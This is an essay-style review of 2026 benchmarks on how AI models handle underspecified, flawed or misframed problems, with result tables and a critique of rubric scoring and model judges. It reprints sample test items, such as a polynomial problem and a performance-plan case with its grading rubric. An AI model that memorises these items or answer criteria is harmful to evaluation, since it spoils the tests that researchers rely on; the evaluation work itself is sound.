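| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

Much of the drop between the first two columns comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that the first three models could solve when nothing was missing, and half of the final set had gaps that had made every earlier attempt fail. The gain from asking questions is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 31 of the 53 points it had lost, so it often asked a useful question but also often failed to. It recovered to 84 per cent when inputs were missing and to 73 per cent when goals were missing.

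Models that could ask questions did not always do so. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts and raised its success rate from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate without help of the models tested on those repairs, at 79 per cent, but it asked in 11 per cent of attempts and gained nothing. Vague wording could also cause more trouble than an omission. An agent that reads "the file" may confidently pick the wrong one, but it may notice that it needs to ask if no file is mentioned.

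Asking a question interrupts the user. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts and completed 65 per cent of the intermediate steps. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and completed 56 per cent. It also asked less often when the missing information didn't matter. The model thus adjusted its behaviour to two competing aims, accuracy and the user's time, though both were in its instructions.

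In all these tasks, somebody had the missing answer. Both tests therefore measure how models handle underspecified problems. They provide weaker evidence about ill-structured problems, where the family may not have decided what matters most.

### A flaw in the problem

Sometimes no extra fact will help because the problem contains a mistake. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected new mathematics problems from mathematicians and students for *Soohak*. Some of the submissions were contradictory, lacked an assumption or had more than one answer, and the team turned 99 of these rejected problems into a test. A model earns credit only if it identifies the flaw, so declining to answer for some other reason doesn't count.

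One of the sound problems in the wider collection shows how easily a solver could miss such a flaw. A polynomial f satisfies

$$f(x+1) = 2f(x) - 5x \quad\text{and}\quad f(f(x)) = 25x + 30,$$

and the solver has to find f(1). The first equation forces f(x) = 5x + 5, which also satisfies the second, so the answer is 10. Suppose that the author had written 31 instead of 30. No polynomial would then satisfy both equations, but a solver who used only the first would still answer 10 and see nothing wrong.

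The models ranked quite differently on flawed problems than on 340 difficult but sound ones. The table gives the average percentage correct over three attempts.

| | Sound problems solved | Flaws identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4 | 26.6 |
| GLM-5 | 9.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0 | 2.7 |

GLM-5 solved less than a third as many sound problems as Gemini 3 Pro but identified more flaws than any other model. Son and colleagues also varied how much computation two of the models could use. This table shows the percentage of problems on which at least one of three attempts was correct.

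| | Sound problems solved | Flaws identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 18.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 26.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort, five times the tokens | 29.7 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary limit | 15.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, five times the tokens | 22.4 | 9.1 |

The fall from 60.6 to 52.5 per cent is a difference of eight of the 99 flawed problems, which is too few to show that longer reasoning makes a model worse at finding flaws. But GPT-OSS-120B became much better at solving problems without becoming better at rejecting flawed ones, so the two abilities don't always improve together.

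Son and colleagues do not identify the cause. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may contribute, because a model trained on thousands of solvable problems gets little practice at rejecting an unsound one. People might also do badly if they trusted whoever set the problem. The five human teams in the study attempted only sound problems, so there is no human score for rejecting unsound ones. The solving scores are out of date, since these models are older than the one that solved hundreds of open problems in October 2026.

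### A problem that nobody has named

In professional work, a request can be complete and consistent but address the wrong problem. A daughter may ask which care home to choose for her mother, who keeps falling, when the mother's tablets are causing the falls. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models notice such mismatches. Most of its 223 tasks come from real incidents in fields such as company acquisitions, contracts and clinical pharmacy. The model receives documents, a request for a piece of work and a neutral instruction to be thorough. This material includes every fact the model needs, but the wording doesn't indicate which ones matter.

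In one task, the model plays a manager drafting the goals for a performance improvement plan, a formal document that states what an employee must do to improve. The case file contains the following facts.

- The employee is a strong senior engineer who has criticised colleagues in front of 147 people and shouted at a director. Three engineers have quit or transferred because of him.
- He is the only person who maintains three critical systems, and their documentation is thin, outdated or missing.
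- An earlier employer dismissed him. He sued for wrongful termination and settled out of court.
- He recently said, "My last company tried to push me out too."
- The personnel department wants documented, specific and measurable goals, and lawyers will review the plan.

The 16 models typically wrote a conventional plan requiring the engineer to deliver a feature, take a constructive part in code reviews and communicate professionally. Maloo thinks this misses the real problem, which is that the engineer is preparing another lawsuit. The engineer could tell a court that his colleagues refused to cooperate in the reviews, or that the manager's idea of professionalism was biased. Maloo therefore thinks the plan should be a legal record, and his rubric has five mandatory criteria.

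1. Each goal depends only on the engineer's own actions.
2. Each goal has an objective, yes-or-no result.
3. Documenting the critical systems is a main goal.
4. The response acknowledges the risk of a lawsuit and explains that the goals must create a defensible record.
5. No goal relies on colleagues' feedback or the manager's opinion.

Requiring the engineer to submit complete instructions for running the login system by a set date would satisfy several of these. Compliance would be easy to verify, and the instructions would end his hold over the system.

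There are five "good-to-have" criteria and five "ideal" ones as well, such as recommending weekly meetings and anticipating his objections. If g and i are the shares of these that a response meets, its score is

$$0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,$$

provided that it meets all five mandatory criteria. Otherwise it scores zero. A response that passes the mandatory criteria, three of the good-to-have ones and two of the ideal ones scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.71. One that fails a single mandatory criterion and meets all the others scores nothing. Every model scored zero on this task, though Maloo estimates that their plans would have earned 40 to 60 per cent under ordinary partial credit.

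The models do seem to have treated the lawsuit as background information, but the rubric is open to dispute. The manager asked only for the goals, so a model could write five legally sound ones and still get zero for not discussing the lawsuit. One "good-to-have" criterion rewards stating that nobody expects the engineer to reform, a statement that a court might hold against the employer. An "ideal" criterion suggests testing his instructions by having a junior engineer follow them. He has already said that the junior engineers aren't qualified to review his code, so he could blame them for a failure, which the first mandatory criterion was meant to prevent.

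The answers to some other tasks are less open to dispute. In one, the model schedules the last day of a football season, when matches that could affect relegation must start at the same time. Eibar will be relegated whatever happens, but its match still matters because a win would bring it level on points with two other teams. The league separates three tied teams by a different method from two, and the change would save one of Eibar's rivals and relegate the other. Only one model noticed this, and most concluded that Eibar's match didn't matter.

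Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a mean score of 22.6 per cent. It met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 21.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 20.4 per cent for GLM-5 Turbo. On the tasks where it scored zero, Claude Opus 4.6 still met about 60 per cent of the good-to-have criteria, so it often produced competent work on what Maloo considers the wrong problem. More effort didn't help GPT-5.4, which passed only 12.8 per cent of tasks at its highest setting. The models also differed in which problems they recognised, as GPT-5.4 passed 21 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed. There were 107 tasks, out of 223, that no model passed.

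The models could have met most of the important criteria and still received these low scores, because the chances multiply, as they do with several instructions at once. A model that met each of five criteria on 77 per cent of tasks, independently, would meet all five on only about 27 per cent.

Maloo argues that the models have the relevant knowledge, because they can explain ideas such as conflicting incentives when asked, but fail to apply it unprompted. However, explaining an idea is easier than applying it to a page of messy facts. Distinguishing a failure to recognise the problem from an inability to solve it would require running the same tasks with a hint about what to look for, which Maloo acknowledges has not been done. There is also no comparison with people. A senior manager would presumably score above 28 per cent on tasks from their own field, but perhaps not on tasks spanning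 pharmacy, football and company law.

### Unstated rules and vague goals

A model may also have to discover a rule from its mistakes. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents process realistic records and receive occasional corrections. Suppose an agent has to count each department's reimbursable flights, and the hidden rule is that a flight qualifies only if its fare is in the currency of a BRICS country (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and some newer members). A correction shows that a fare in rupees counts. The agent will get the next fare, in South African rand, wrong if it just adds rupees to a list instead of working out which category explains the correction.

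A single correction fits many categories (the rupee, for example, is also an Asian currency), so a careful agent would keep several possibilities open until later corrections ruled some out. The benchmark's developers use language models to check that the task's label and one example don't reveal the category. They also include a frozen agent that never updates what it knows. The benchmark tests something like Simon's picture of a problem that changes as the solver learns more, although the designers know the rule from the start.

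A model given a vague goal has more to work out for itself. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often begin learning with an aim such as "improve at research", and then have to interpret it, find their own weaknesses, choose how to learn and judge whether they have improved. Research on self-improving models usually starts with tasks and measures that people have specified, so the model only has to raise a score.

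*RSI-Env* (2026) compares an agent's attempts to improve its own system under three goals of differing precision: a general request, a request to improve a named ability such as reasoning, and a goal that comes with feedback from the benchmark itself. The table shows the resulting percentages on three tests.

| | General goal | Named ability | Benchmark feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
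| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks, best of three) | 9.0 | 14.6 | 18.0 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 77.2 | 88.0 | 65.6 |

With only the general goal, the agent raised its accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond from 65.2 to 73.2 per cent by changing the software around the model without changing its weights. More precise goals led to much better results on the computer tasks. The differences in mathematics mean little, since AIME has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

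Improving one ability often made another worse. When the goal was to improve its knowledge, the agent reached 88.0 per cent on SimpleQA but fell to 53.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, well below its starting score. A person trying to become more knowledgeable would probably not want to get worse at science. The agent either didn't check for this or accepted it. Even with the general goal, the researchers measured improvement on benchmarks they had chosen, so an agent that decided to get better at giving advice would have received no credit for it.

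### Tests on which models do better

Models have done well on some tasks that leave many decisions to them. Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. Nobody could have listed the useful experiments in advance, so the model had to do more than carry out someone else's plan.

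FrontierCode tests whether an AI's change to a real software project is good enough for the project's maintainers to accept. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build it, and each task took about 40 hours of work. The agent receives the project's code and a description of one issue. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests check the change, and a rubric written by maintainers covers things such as style, the project's conventions and whether the change breaks anything else. A change passes only if it has no fault that a maintainer would reject it for. On version 2.0, released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the highest score in its developer's comparison.

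FrontierCode was tested on newer models and is scored differently from KWBench, so this doesn't prove that it is easier. But an agent in a software project can find many of the unstated requirements by reading the existing code, and can run its change to see what breaks. Experiments give similar feedback, and comparing their efficiency requires a measure of progress. In both cases the model has to work out how to reach a goal that someone else has set. The engineer's personnel file is different, because a manager who misreads it may not learn of the mistake until there is a court case.

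### Scoring a test without a fixed answer

To grade whether a model has found the real problem, someone must first decide what that problem is. Pu and colleagues know which sentence they deleted, and Maloo wrote down the expert's reading of each case. Roitblat would say that they have already structured the problem, but they didn't share that structure with the model, so a model that passes has done its own structuring. The more serious difficulty is that a model with a different and better reading would fail. For example, a model that advised the manager to talk to the engineer before writing any plan would score zero on Maloo's criteria, even if that was good advice.

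Deleting a sentence from a finished task partly avoids this difficulty, because the original task shows what was missing. But this method limits the test to problems that were once complete. Maloo's cases are closer to the problems professionals face, which also makes them harder to grade.

Model judges add another source of error because their verdicts can be unstable. Maloo's judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checks one criterion at a time, which is much easier than finding the problem unaided. (The same model passed only 13.5 per cent of the tasks when it was tested on them.) But a response that fails any criterion scores zero, so a judge that wrongly rejected 3 per cent of the criteria that responses met would fail about 14 per cent of the responses that deserved to pass. Maloo used only one judge and lists this as a limitation.

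Human judges also disagree. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of research proposals, labelled using the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. The company estimates that a human researcher would agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time, so a model that matched 77 per cent of them would be doing about as well as a researcher, and its other answers would not all be mistakes. The company looked for cases on which people agree, because the labels would otherwise mean little. This leaves out choices that divide experts, which may well include a family's decision about an ageing parent.

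### Base models and reasoning models

No result from QuestBench, LHAW, *Soohak* or KWBench isolates the effect of a training stage. Son and colleagues switched on reasoning for every model, and the agents in LHAW were all commercial models with extensive further training. In QuestBench, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 23 percentage points on logic and 18 on planning, which suggests that training a model to reason helps it find the right question, but the two models may also differ in other ways. Asking ordinary models to write a chain of thought did not consistently improve their performance on those problems.

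A suitable comparison would follow one model through its training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes ASAP, a method for running base models as agents and recording what they do at each step. Its developers applied it to checkpoints from different stages of pre-training and compared base models with their further-trained versions. The base models' ranking stayed the same after they all received the same light fine-tuning, so the method seems to measure something that further training preserves. Researchers could use it to test whether base models ask about missing goals or notice contradictions.

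The same approach could also test Maloo's explanation for the failures in KWBench. Maloo suspects that training on human preferences teaches models to be cooperative and accept a request as it stands, without questioning the person making it or looking for hidden motives. Maloo also suggests that most professional writing is cooperative, in which case a base model would already have the habit. If preference training is the cause, the base model should mention the engineer's lawsuit or the mother's tablets more often than the finished model does, at least with a prompt that gets it to write advice. If the habit comes from professional writing, both models should miss these details about equally often.
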